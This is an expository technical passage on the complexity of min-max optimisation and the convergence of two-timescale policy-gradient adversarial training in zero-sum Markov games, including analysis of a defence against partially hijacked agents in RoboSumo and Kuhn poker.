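All of these games are examples of min-max optimisation, in which one player chooses x to minimise a function f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. A method that worked for every smooth f would settle the question of convergence for Markov games too. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, gave strong evidence that no efficient method of this kind exists. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, and researchers often cite it by that year.)

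In general, a stable pair of strategies, where neither player can gain by changing only their own, may not exist. For example, suppose the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and f(x, y) = (x − y)². The minimiser always wants to match the maximiser, and the maximiser always wants to move away. Deciding whether even an approximately stable pair exists is NP-hard. A weaker goal is a local solution, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a short distance δ. Local solutions always exist if δ is small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. Its hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game that is not zero-sum.

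The paper also proves a bound that relies on no unproved assumption about complexity classes. In the worst case, any algorithm that can only query the values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε and two measures of how sharply f varies. For minimisation alone, a number proportional to 1/ε is enough. A minimiser can lower f at every step, so it cannot cycle, but with two players there may be no quantity that falls at every step, as in rock-paper-scissors.

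The 2020 proof used constraints that tied the two players' choices together. This left a gap for Markov games, where an attacker's choice of policy does not restrict which policies the victim may use. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) closed the gap by proving that the problem is still PPAD-hard when the players choose independently. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) extended the exponential query bound to independent choices.

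In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that min-max optimization is hard even for quadratic polynomials. In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that even if each player controls a single number, any deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case to reach accuracy ε. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy therefore roughly triples the bound.

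These theorems imply that, unless PPAD problems are easy to solve, we can't prove that adversarial training converges quickly using only the fact that the victim's value is a smooth function of the two policies. Even if PPAD problems are easy, the query bounds rule out a fast method that uses only values and gradients. A proof of fast convergence therefore has to use some property specific to Markov games.

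Two-player zero-sum Markov games always have an equilibrium. If the trainer knows the rules and the game is small, Shapley's method can approximate it by repeatedly solving a matrix game at each state, which multiplies the error by at most γ each time. The hardness results do not show that these games are hard, and they do not explain the cycling in rock-paper-scissors. Anyone can solve that game by hand, and the cycling comes from how the gradient updates work.

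Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich also show that in Markov games with tabular policies, the value satisfies gradient dominance for each player, as long as the starting distribution covers the states that matter. Smooth functions in general lack this property. It means that if neither player can improve by a small change, neither can improve much by a large one, so every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. Gradient dominance alone does not make training converge, because rock-paper-scissors has it too, and simultaneous gradient steps still spiral away from the equilibrium of that game.

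The property can disappear when a neural network replaces the table, because a small change to the network's weights changes its behaviour in many states at once. It also does not hold for teams whose members choose their actions independently. The June 2026 paper proves that finding an equilibrium between two such teams is PPAD-hard, even in a one-step zero-sum game.

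## When do a slow learner and a fast learner reach an equilibrium?

In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that takes small steps becomes hard to exploit if the attacker answers each step with a best response. In a larger game, the trainer has to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem to find that response after every update to the victim. Letting both players take gradient steps, with the attacker's steps much larger, requires less computation.

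Suppose the victim's step size is h\_x and the attacker's is h\_y, and let u and v again be their deviations from the equal mix. If we divide each squared length by that player's step size, the earlier calculation shows that |u|²/h\_x + |v|²/h\_y grows by a factor of 1 + 3h\_x h\_y per step. The players therefore still spiral outward, but the victim's largest deviation is now only √(h\_x/h\_y) times the attacker's. The attacker's deviation cannot exceed 0.82, the distance from the equal mix to a single pure move. If the attacker's steps are 100 times larger, the victim ends up circling within about 0.08 of the equal mix. It never settles, but none of the policies it circles through is bad, since their exploitability is at most about 0.12.

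In their paper on independent policy gradient methods, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every two-player zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions, provided that the game always has some chance of stopping and episodes start in a wide enough range of states.

### The game and the update rule

The theorem assumes that the game stops with probability at least ζ > 0 at every step, whatever the players do. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2021) object in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that this assumption is not standard and is hard to check in practice. The objection is weaker if the trainer discounts rewards, because discounting by γ has the same effect on expected returns as stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the trainer chooses γ. The sumo wrestler stays upright with probability at most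 0.9 at each step and the trainer discounts its rewards by 0.9, so its game continues with probability at most 0.81, and ζ = 0.19.

Both policies are tabular, with some random exploration. In state s the victim takes action a with probability (1 − q\_x)·x\_{s,a} + q\_x/A, where x is its table, A is the number of actions and q\_x is the exploration rate. The attacker does the same with its own table y and rate q\_y. The paper calls the learning "independent" because each player sees the state, its own actions and the rewards, but not the other player's actions or policy.

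Let f(x, y) be the victim's expected loss, which is minus its return. The victim's exploitability is then

Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

After each episode, both players update at once:

x ← P(x − η\_x·ĝ\_x) and y ← P(y + η\_y·ĝ\_y).

Here η\_x and η\_y are the step sizes, and P projects the result back to valid probabilities. The gradient estimates ĝ come from REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992 that credits each action in an episode with the episode's total reward, divided by the probability of that action, so actions from episodes that went well become more likely.

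These estimates are correct on average but very noisy, because they divide by the action's probability, which is small for rare actions. Exploration sets a minimum for these probabilities, which keeps the variance of the victim's estimate below 24A²/(q\_x ζ⁴). For the wrestler with q\_x = 0.1, that bound is about 740,000, though the wrestler's return is never above 5.26. The learners need small steps partly to average out this noise.

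### States that are hard to reach

A gradient method learns how to act in a state only by visiting it. Suppose the wrestler could win from a clinch, but it currently fights badly there and never enters one. Fighting slightly better in a clinch would change nothing, since the wrestler is never in one. Entering clinches more often would make its results worse, since it fights badly there. The wrestler is stuck, even though changing both habits a lot would help. The trainer can fix this by starting some bouts in a clinch.

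The mismatch coefficient C measures how well the starting distribution covers the states that matter. Let ρ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s, and let d(s) be the share of time that the players spend there. Then

C = max over y, min over best responses x to y, of the largest d(s)/ρ(s),

or the same expression with the players' roles swapped, whichever is larger. For example, if a best-responding player spends 20% of its time in a state where one episode in 1,000 begins, C may be as high as 200. If no episode begins there, the ratio is infinite and the theorem may not apply.

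The definition of C includes only pairs of policies in which one player best-responds to the other. Many earlier results required a bounded ratio for all pairs, a condition known as concentrability. Daskalakis and colleagues use a five-state game to show that their condition is weaker. Episodes never start in one of the states, and the players reach it only if both choose badly. Since a best-responding player never chooses badly, C is finite, while the concentrability coefficient is infinite.

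A trainer who can start episodes in any state can keep C no larger than the number of states, S, by choosing the starting state uniformly at random. However, the theorem then bounds the victim's average performance over all starting states, and the victim's shortfall from a single state could be S times the average.

### The theorem

Let ε be the accuracy the trainer wants. The theorem sets the victim's step size in proportion to ε^10.5 and the attacker's in proportion to ε^6, with exploration rates in proportion to ε for the victim and ε² for the attacker. After N episodes, the average exploitability of the victim's policies x₁, …, x\_N satisfies

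E[(Φ(x₁) + … + Φ(x\_N))/N] ≤ min Φ + ε,

where N grows polynomially with 1/ε, C, 1/ζ and the numbers of states and actions. The table leaves out every factor except ε.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's step size | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²¹ |
| Attacker's step size | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Attacker's step size divided by victim's | 32,000 | 10⁹ |
| Episodes | 3 × 10¹² | 10²⁵ |

The other factors are worse. The paper's appendix gives the number of episodes as proportional to

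M^10.75 · S^1.25 · C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · ζ^48.5),

where M is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The sumo game has one state in which anything happens, two actions each and C = 1. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10⁵⁰ episodes, for a game that takes a few lines to solve by hand. The humanoid players that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained for at most 1.36 billion steps.

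These numbers are upper bounds, so training may converge much sooner. Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to make the bound tight and say that it can "almost certainly be improved". The theorem matters because the bound is polynomial, and no such guarantee existed before for independent policy gradient in these games.

### Why it works

The first ingredient is gradient dominance, the property that a player with no small improvement left has no large one either. In exact form, for any pair of policies,

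f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y) ≤ C · (G/ζ + 2q\_x/ζ³).

The left side is what the victim could gain by switching to a best response against this attacker. G is the highest rate at which the victim can improve by moving its table towards another table, and the last term is what the victim loses by exploring. A matching inequality holds for the attacker, so neither player has bad local optima while the other does not change.

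The factor C/ζ comes from comparing two sums. The victim's possible gain is a sum over states of how much better the victim could act in each one, weighted by the time a best response would spend there. The gradient involves the same improvements, but weights them by the time the current policy spends in each state. The current policy visits each state at least as often as episodes start there, and episodes last at most 1/ζ steps on average, so the two weights differ by a factor of at most C/ζ. In the clinch example the factor is infinite, and the gradient can vanish at a bad policy.

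Gradient dominance also holds in games that aren't zero-sum. In *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) use it for games with any number of players and any rewards, but they prove only that policy gradient converges to certain stable equilibria if it starts near one. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors isn't stable in their sense, so a proof that covers every zero-sum game needs another way to deal with the attacker's movement.

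#### Minimising the worst case

The victim's real aim is to minimise Φ, its loss against the attacker's best response. Φ inherits gradient dominance from f. At a policy x with a single best response y, the gradient of Φ equals the gradient of f(x, y) with y held fixed (Danskin's theorem). If that gradient is small, x is nearly a best response to y. No policy can have a worst-case loss below the lowest loss achievable against y, so x must also be nearly as robust as the most robust policy.

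The difficulty is that Φ can have kinks where the attacker's best response changes. If the wrestler braces with probability p, its exploitability is

Φ(p) = −1/(0.55 − 0.36p) for p ≤ ½, when the attacker shoves,

Φ(p) = −1/(0.19 + 0.36p) for p ≥ ½, when the attacker pulls.

It falls from −1.82 at p = 0 to −2.70 at p = ½, then rises back to −1.82. The slope is −2.63 just to the left of the minimum and +2.63 just to the right. So the gradient doesn't shrink as the wrestler approaches the most robust policy, and we can't use a shrinking gradient, the usual sign, to tell that the minimisation is nearly finished.

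The proof therefore tracks a smoothed version of Φ called the Moreau envelope,

Φ\_λ(x) = min over x′ of [Φ(x′) + |x′ − x|²/(2λ)].

The envelope is the lowest value the victim could find nearby when a penalty for distance is added to Φ. Near the wrestler's kink, Φ is close to −2.70 + 2.63|t|, where t = p − ½. With λ = 0.01, the envelope of this V is the parabola −2.70 + 50t² when |t| is below about 0.026. Further out, it runs parallel to the V, about 0.03 lower. Unlike the gradient of Φ, the envelope's gradient shrinks to zero at the minimum.

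This kind of smoothing works because the kinks in Φ point only downwards. The loss against any single attacker is smooth, with a curvature of at least −ℓ for some constant ℓ, so adding (ℓ/2)|x|² to it gives a convex function. Φ(x) + (ℓ/2)|x|² is the maximum of these convex functions, so it is convex too, and this makes the envelope of Φ smooth when λ = 1/(2ℓ). If the envelope's gradient at x is small, there is a point near x where Φ is almost flat. By gradient dominance, Φ is almost minimal at that point, and because Φ can't change much over a short distance, it is almost minimal at x too.

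#### Keeping the attacker close to a best response

The victim doesn't know the gradient of Φ. It follows the gradient of its loss against the current attacker, which may not be a best response. Let Δ = Φ(x) − f(x, y) be the attacker's shortfall. The proof shows that, on average, one update changes the smoothed exploitability by at most

−(η\_x/4)·|∇Φ\_λ(x)|² + 2η\_x·ℓ·Δ + (a constant)·η\_x².

The first term is progress, the second is the error from a weak attacker, and the third is the effect of noise and finite steps. The calculation for rock-paper-scissors against a best-responding attacker had the same form without the second term. If the attacker computed an exact best response every time, Δ would always be zero and the victim would need a number of updates proportional to ε⁻⁴, not counting the work of computing each best response. Daskalakis and colleagues say their argument also covers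 this version.

To bound Δ, the proof considers how well the attacker is doing in its own smoothed problem. Each attacker update improves this by about η\_y times the square of the attacker's gradient, apart from noise. Each victim update can undo at most an amount proportional to η\_x. The total improvement has a ceiling, so the attacker's gradient can't stay large for long. Over T updates, its average square is at most of the order of

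1/(η\_y T) + η\_x/η\_y + η\_y.

By gradient dominance on the attacker's side, Δ is at most proportional to the gradient itself. The attacker's average shortfall therefore includes a term of order √(η\_x/η\_y), the same square root that set the width of the victim's cycle in rock-paper-scissors. This term shrinks as the attacker's learning rate grows relative to the victim's, which is why a fast attacker can stand in for a best response.

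The step sizes follow from this bound. To bring the envelope's gradient down to ε, its square must fall to ε², so Δ must be about ε² and the attacker's squared gradient about ε⁴. This requires η\_y and η\_x/η\_y to each be about ε⁴, which makes η\_x about ε⁸. The number of updates is then about 1/(ε²η\_x) = ε⁻¹⁰. The paper proves this as a separate theorem for any smooth f(x, y) with gradient dominance on both sides, including functions that don't come from a game.

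Estimating gradients with REINFORCE raises the number of episodes from ε⁻¹⁰ to ε^−12.5. Exploration has to be rare enough not to spoil the result, with rates of about ε for the victim and ε² for the attacker. Rarer exploration makes the gradient estimates noisier, so the step sizes must shrink further, from ε⁴ to ε^6 for the attacker and from ε⁸ to ε^10.5 for the victim.

Timescale separation guarantees less without gradient dominance. For general smooth functions, *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a fixed, finite ratio between the step sizes is enough for convergence, but only to certain local solutions.

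### What the trainer gets

The theorem is an average-iterate guarantee, meaning that a policy picked at random from the N victim policies has an expected exploitability within ε of the lowest possible. The chance that its exploitability is more than 10ε above the lowest is at most 10%. Most of the policies are therefore good, so the trainer can keep a single one instead of averaging action probabilities as in rock-paper-scissors.

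But the theorem doesn't identify the good policies, and the last one may be bad. The trainer could compute each candidate's exploitability exactly in a small game, but could only test it against newly trained attackers in a large one. Daskalakis and colleagues left a guarantee for the final policy as an open problem. In their experiments, the extragradient method reached equilibrium in small games with equal step sizes, but they could not prove that it always does.

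The guarantee covers only the slow player, which is enough if the goal is to train a defender in that role. The attacker's policies may not approach an equilibrium, but a second run with the attacker as the slow player would produce a good attacker.

The players must also agree in advance on who is slow. Daskalakis and colleagues treat this as a limitation, since two truly independent learners couldn't arrange it. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022) add in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* that a faster opponent can exploit the slow player while both are learning. Neither point matters much in adversarial training, because one trainer runs both players and the losses occur in simulation. Liu and colleagues use the same split between slow and fast learners in their defence against a partly controlled agent.

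### Faster rates since 2020

Later work has greatly improved the rate. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) divides this work into two approaches. Some methods treat the whole game as a single min-max problem, as Daskalakis and colleagues did, and others work state by state, as Shapley's method does.

Within the first approach, the main improvement has been to change the game slightly so that the kinks disappear. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, pay each player a small bonus for acting randomly. This gives every policy a unique best response, so the attacker no longer jumps. By gradually shrinking the bonus to zero, they reach accuracy ε in the original game after a number of updates proportional to ε⁻³, and the bound holds for the final policy. They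 assume exact gradients, however, which require knowing the rules of the game. (They also say that Daskalakis and colleagues derived no explicit rate, but the ε^−12.5 bound is in that paper's appendix.)

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) penalises the fast player for concentrating on a few states and actions. The fast player's best response then changes smoothly with the slow player's policy, and the worst-case loss has no kinks. With alternating updates and separate step sizes, the method needs about ε⁻⁶ iterations using sampled play, or ε^−5.5 if the fast player takes many steps for each of the slow player's. The guarantee covers the best policy pair found during training. The paper tests the method on a version of rock-paper-scissors with memory and a useless fourth move, using the same step size of 0.1 for both players. Exploitability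 still fell to a small positive value set by the strength of the penalty, so the penalty seems to provide much of the stability in practice.

The second approach includes the method of Zhao and colleagues, which needs about ε⁻⁶ samples and requires one controller to train both players. Cen and colleagues use equal step sizes and add a bonus for randomness. If the players know the rules, this method takes about S/((1 − γ)⁵ε) iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With one state, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is a million iterations. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) proves a bound of about ε⁻⁴ steps of play for players that learn independently with no knowledge of the rules. The bound holds for the players' current policies throughout training.

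| | Work needed for accuracy ε | What the players learn from | Policies covered | Condition on reaching states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | ε^−12.5 episodes | Sampled play | Average over training, slow player only | Finite mismatch coefficient |
| Zhao and colleagues | ε⁻⁶ samples | Sampled play, one controller | One player's | Finite concentrability coefficient |
| Zeng and colleagues | ε⁻³ updates | Exact gradients | Final | Every state can start an episode |
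| Cen and colleagues | ε⁻¹ iterations | Known rules | Final, both players | None |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues | ε⁻⁶ iterations | Sampled play | Best found, both players | Every state can start an episode |
| Zhang | ε⁻⁴ steps | Sampled play | Current, both players | Play reaches every state under all policies |

The units differ, so the exponents give only a rough comparison. An exact gradient, for instance, may require as much computation as a very large number of sampled episodes.

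The mismatch coefficient has been harder to remove than the large exponents. Cen and colleagues avoid it because a player that knows the rules can update every state at every iteration, including states nobody visits. Zhang replaces it with a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever the players do. This condition suits a game that goes on forever but fails for a sumo bout that ends with a fall, because no policy leads from fallen back to standing. Zhao and colleagues point to a single-agent example in which policy gradient necessarily depends on how well the starting states cover the other states.

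Daskalakis and colleagues mention one algorithm, Nash V-learning, that learns from sampled play without any mismatch coefficient. Unlike the policies their own method produces, its policies depend on the history of the game as well as the current state. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) also removes the coefficient, which it says "can scale prohibitively with the size of the state space". But its result is for games in which a single function approximately tracks what each player gains by changing policy, and a contest between a victim and its attacker is generally not such a game.

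## What is proved for a defence against a hijacked agent?

The 2020 theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues covers an attacker that chooses every action of the other player. A hijacker may have less control, for instance because the agent's operator repeatedly regains it. Liu and colleagues extended the theory to this kind of partial control. In their motivating example, an attacker that cannot access the readings of an air traffic control radar takes over a commercial drone and uses it to interfere with the radar.

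### The attack budget

Before the hijacking, the other agent follows a benign policy β. Afterwards, at each step, it follows β with probability 1 − ε and the attacker's policy α with probability ε. Liu and colleagues call ε the attack budget. A budget of 0 means no attack, and a budget of 1 gives the attacker full control, as in the work of Gleave and colleagues. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor used the same mixture in 2019 for a single agent whose own actions an attacker sometimes replaces.

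The victim's exploitability now depends on the budget and on β:

Expl(π) = −min over α of V(π, (1 − ε)β + εα).

Three policies take part in this contest, so it doesn't look like a two-player game. But β never changes, and a policy that never changes can go into the rules. Suppose the victim takes action a in state s, and b is the action the attacker would take if it had control. Define a new game with rewards and transitions

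r\_ε(s, a, b) = (1 − ε) Σ\_b′ β(b′ | s) r(s, a, b′) + ε r(s, a, b),

T\_ε(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − ε) Σ\_b′ β(b′ | s) T(s′ | s, a, b′) + ε T(s′ | s, a, b).

Each line averages over who has control. If the attacker draws b from α, every state of the new game has the same expected reward and next-state probabilities as in the old game against the mixture (1 − ε)β + εα. So every pair of policies (π, α) has the same value in both games and visits the same states equally often. The new game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum Markov game in which the attacker fully controls its own side.

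The theory for full control therefore also applies here. For example, gradient dominance holds in the averaged game because it holds in every tabular zero-sum Markov game with a finite mismatch coefficient. Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove it for hijacking.

The sumo wrestler example shows the effect of the budget. Suppose the wrestler's opponent always shoves, but a hijacker who prefers to pull gains partial control of it. If the wrestler always braces, the hijacker pulls whenever it can, and the wrestler stays up with probability 0.9 − 0.4ε at each step, so its worst-case value is 1/(0.19 + 0.36ε).

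| Victim's policy | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brace | 5.26 | 3.36 | 2.70 | 2.26 | 1.82 |
| Equal mix | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

The most robust policy is to always brace when the budget is below 0.5, and it switches abruptly to the equal mix above 0.5. A trainer who prepares for full control when the real budget is 0.3 loses 0.66 of worst-case return, and one who prepares for a budget of 0.3 when the adversary has full control loses 0.88.

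### How much harm a small budget can do

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a hijacking with budget ε changes the return of a fixed victim by at most

2ε/(1 − γ)².

The bound has two parts. First, the hijacking changes the expected reward in any given state by at most 2ε. Second, it changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 2ε in total at each step. These shifts build up over the rest of the game, so the discounted shares of time spent in each state change by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. Adding the two changes, 2ε and 2γε/(1 − γ), and dividing by 1 − γ, which turns an average reward into a return, gives the bound.

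Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a large enough budget to do serious damage. They contrast this with image classifiers, where a tiny perturbation can change the answer completely. However, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound gives no information once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, therefore, the bound does not rule out that an attacker who controls one step in 200 could eliminate the agent's entire return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

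It is loose, and a different way of counting does better. Until the attacker first gets control, nothing about the game has changed. By step t (counting from 0) it has had control at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1), and from then on each reward can fall by at most 1. Adding up the discounted losses gives

ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)),

which stays below the maximum return for every budget short of full control. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005 it allows a loss of 33 out of 100. At ε = 0.3 it allows 98 out of 100, so the contrast with image classifiers holds only for very small budgets or short games. These are worst cases over all games, of course. The bracing wrestler, with γ = 0.9, loses only 0.10 to a hijacker with a budget of 0.01, while the published bound allows 2.

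### Why a small budget is hard to notice

The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' study won by lying on the floor in strange positions, and a still picture is enough to reveal such an attack. But when the attack budget is small, the hijacked agent mostly behaves as usual. The bound on the change in state visits, 2γε/(1 − γ), limits how different the game can look from normal play.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.198, where 2 would mean that the two games have no states in common. Suppose a game is as likely as not to involve a hijacker, and a guard sees one snapshot from it, drawn according to these discounted shares. Even with perfect knowledge of both distributions, the guard would guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The bound stops being informative at ε = (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 here.

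A detector could also monitor how the environment responds to the victim's actions. Some earlier stealthy attacks falsify a single agent's observations or actions, and a detector with an accurate model of the environment can catch the resulting inconsistencies. A hijacked agent doesn't change the environment's dynamics. Liu and colleagues prove that, from the victim's side, the probabilities of what follows any action shift no more than the other agent's policy does, and so by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event).

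Both results concern a single observation of the game, and a guard who watches for longer collects more evidence. If the benign opponent never pulls, the first pull exposes the hijacker. At ε = 0.001, this takes about 1,000 steps on average if the hijacker pulls at every opportunity. Liu and colleagues accept that comparing actions or rewards could feasibly detect attacks, but argue that each agent's actions and rewards are private in many decentralised systems.

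The experiments on stealth used RoboSumo, a set of simulated sumo bouts between robots with the bodies of ants, bugs or spiders. Compared with a full-control attacker that won equally often, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 shifted the victim's most variable observations much less. In all three kinds of bout, budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 also moved the distribution of states less than full control did. These budgets are far above the range where the theorem is informative, unless γ is below about 0.77, so this evidence for stealth is purely experimental. It consists of video clips and distances between distributions, and does not include a detector's success rate.

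### Two ways to train the victim

Liu and colleagues give two training algorithms, both based on timescale separation. Algorithm 1 uses a full best response:

1. Start from a random victim policy.
2. Find the attacker policy α that minimises the victim's value V(π, (1 − ε)β + εα).
3. Holding α fixed, move the victim one small gradient step towards a higher value, and project the result back to valid probabilities.
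4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then pick one of the victim policies at random, with probability proportional to the step size used in its round.

This is the only one of the five schemes that worked in rock-paper-scissors. Step 2 takes little computation if the game tree is small enough to search or the attacker has few states and actions. Otherwise, every round takes a lot.

Algorithm 2 replaces step 2 with a single gradient step. Writing V\_ε for the value in the averaged game, the players update together:

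α ← P(α − η\_α ∇\_α V\_ε(π, α)),

π ← P(π + η\_π ∇\_π V\_ε(π, α)).

P is again the projection, and the victim's step size η\_π is much smaller than the attacker's, η\_α. Any standard policy-gradient method, such as PPO, can compute the steps. The trainer picks the final victim as in Algorithm 1.

### The convergence theorem

For any budget between 0 and 1 and any accuracy δ, Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues guarantees for both algorithms that

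(Expl(π₁) + … + Expl(π\_T))/T ≤ min Expl + δ.

The number of rounds T is polynomial in 1/δ, the mismatch coefficient, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1 − γ). In the published theorem for Algorithm 1, the victim's step size is proportional to δ and T is proportional to δ⁻². For Algorithm 2, the victim's step size is proportional to δ⁸ and the attacker's to δ⁴. In the lemma behind the Algorithm 2 result, from Daskalakis and colleagues, T is proportional to δ⁻¹⁰.

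The δ⁻² rate seems to rest on a slip. The proof first shows that the squared length of the gradient of the smoothed exploitability (the Moreau envelope) averages at most a constant divided by √T. It then needs a lemma showing that a small gradient implies low exploitability. In the original lemma, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a policy's excess exploitability is at most a constant times the length of this gradient, but Liu and colleagues state the bound with the length squared.

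The squared version fails for the sumo wrestler under full control. If it braces with probability ½ + t for small t, its exploitability is about 2.63|t| above the minimum. With the smoothing used earlier, the envelope's gradient is 100t. Its square, 10,000t², shrinks faster than the excess as t approaches zero, so no constant makes the inequality hold. With the original lemma, the average excess falls like T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/2). That gives δ⁻⁴ rounds with a step size proportional to δ², matching the rate Daskalakis and colleagues mention for a best-responding opponent.

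| | Algorithm 1, as published | Algorithm 1, with the original lemma | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's step size | δ | δ² | δ⁸ |
| Attacker's step size | Full best response | Full best response | δ⁴ |
| Rounds | δ⁻² | δ⁻⁴ | δ⁻¹⁰ |
| Rounds for δ = 0.1, other factors left out | 100 | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ |

The corrected rate is slower, but δ⁻⁴ is still polynomial, so the conclusion holds. A different proof might recover the faster rate. The other factors are enormous, as in the 2020 theorem. For the wrestler with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the constants in the appendix and the original lemma give a bound of more than 10²⁵ rounds of Algorithm 1, each with a full best response. Running that many rounds is impractical, though real training could settle far sooner. The theorem rules out endless cycling without improvement, but it doesn't provide a practical stopping point for training.

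### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on these conditions:

- Both policies are tabular, so the numbers of states and actions must be finite. Both players see the full state.
- The mismatch coefficient is finite. It now depends on the budget, since a hijacker with little control may rarely manage to bring about some states. It is still infinite if every bout begins from the same stance and other postures matter later.
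- The gradients are exact. Computing them requires the rules of the game, or more sampled play than anyone could collect.
- The trainer knows the benign policy β and the budget ε. Knowing β is realistic for a company that built both agents, and less so when the other agent belongs to someone else.
- The guarantee is for the average over training, not for the final policy.

The budget also describes an attacker who gets control at random, with the same probability at every step, and cannot choose when. A hijacker that controls the agent for 5% of a game and chooses which 5% would probably do more damage. Jiang and colleagues' results on critical states support this, although they disrupted the victim's own actions rather than an opponent's. A trainer who fears such an attacker can set ε = 1, which covers every pattern of control but makes the victim more cautious.

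Liu and colleagues say their result extends easily to a guarantee for the final policy, using the bonus for randomness from Zeng and colleagues, and to a guarantee for gradients estimated from samples, but they prove neither extension. Both look right because of the averaged game, which the trainer can simulate by letting the attacker choose an action at every step and then drawing at random whether the hijacked agent carries it out. The 2020 theorem for sampled play then applies directly, with its δ^−12.5 episodes. The result of Zeng and colleagues also applies if every state can start an episode and the gradients are exact. Combining these two results is not enough to get both extensions at once.

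By the same reasoning, any theorem about finite two-player zero-sum Markov games, including those for the faster methods developed since, also covers a hijacker with a budget, provided the averaged game meets the theorem's conditions. On a small game, a trainer who knows the rules, β and ε could use Shapley's method instead of gradient training. Theorem 5.3 adds a guarantee for something closer to what practitioners do, which is to run two learners against each other at different speeds.

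One attacker may control several agents, as long as it directs them jointly. Liu and colleagues leave the case of several independent attackers with their own interests to future work.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker with three cards. Each of two players gets one card, and there is a single round of betting. A computer can search the whole game tree, so it can find a best response and measure exploitability exactly.

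Liu and colleagues trained victims with Algorithm 1, with Algorithm 2 at several ratios of the two step sizes, and with equal step sizes. They ran each scheme with two policy-gradient methods, A2C and regret policy gradient. With both methods, Algorithm 1 converged fastest, reached the lowest exploitability, and varied least between runs. With a large enough ratio, Algorithm 2 came close to Algorithm 1 and beat training with equal step sizes.

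The ordering agrees with the theory, since timescale separation helped, but nobody had proved that it would help in this setting. The theorem does not cover the experiment because the policies were neural networks with a hidden layer of 128 units, the trainers estimated the gradients from small batches of games, and a poker player does not see its opponent's card.

### RoboSumo

Computing an exact best response is infeasible in RoboSumo, where each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Liu and colleagues trained victims with Algorithm 2, using PPO for the gradient steps. They compared it with equal step sizes, self-play, and fictitious play, in which each player learns to beat the average of its opponent's past policies. Each method ran for 30 million training steps.

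The experiments tracked the victim's score during training, counting a win as 1 and a tie as ½, and the length of its gradient. With two timescales, the score soon levelled off and the gradient became small, while with equal step sizes both fluctuated. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a victim that learns slowly will have a smoother curve whether or not it is improving against its worst case, and because the published score curves show a single run.

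The better test froze each victim after training and used PPO to train a new attacker against it for 20 million steps, with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. At all three budgets, attackers scored lowest against the victims trained on two timescales.

They also tested what happens when the trainer assumes the wrong budget. The table gives the attacker's score, so lower is better for the victim.

| Budget assumed in training | Real budget 0.3 | Real budget 0.7 | Real budget 1 |
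|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Every defended victim did better than the undefended one. In each column the victim trained for the real budget did best, as theory predicts for fully trained victims. Within each row the attacker's score rises with its budget. This must also be true of perfect attackers, since one with more control can always behave benignly part of the time. Underestimating the attacker did more harm than overestimating it, as it did for the toy wrestler. Assuming 0.3 when the attacker had full control left the victim 0.21 worse off, while assuming full control when the budget was 0.3 left it 0.06 worse off. It therefore seems better to guess high if the budget is uncertain.

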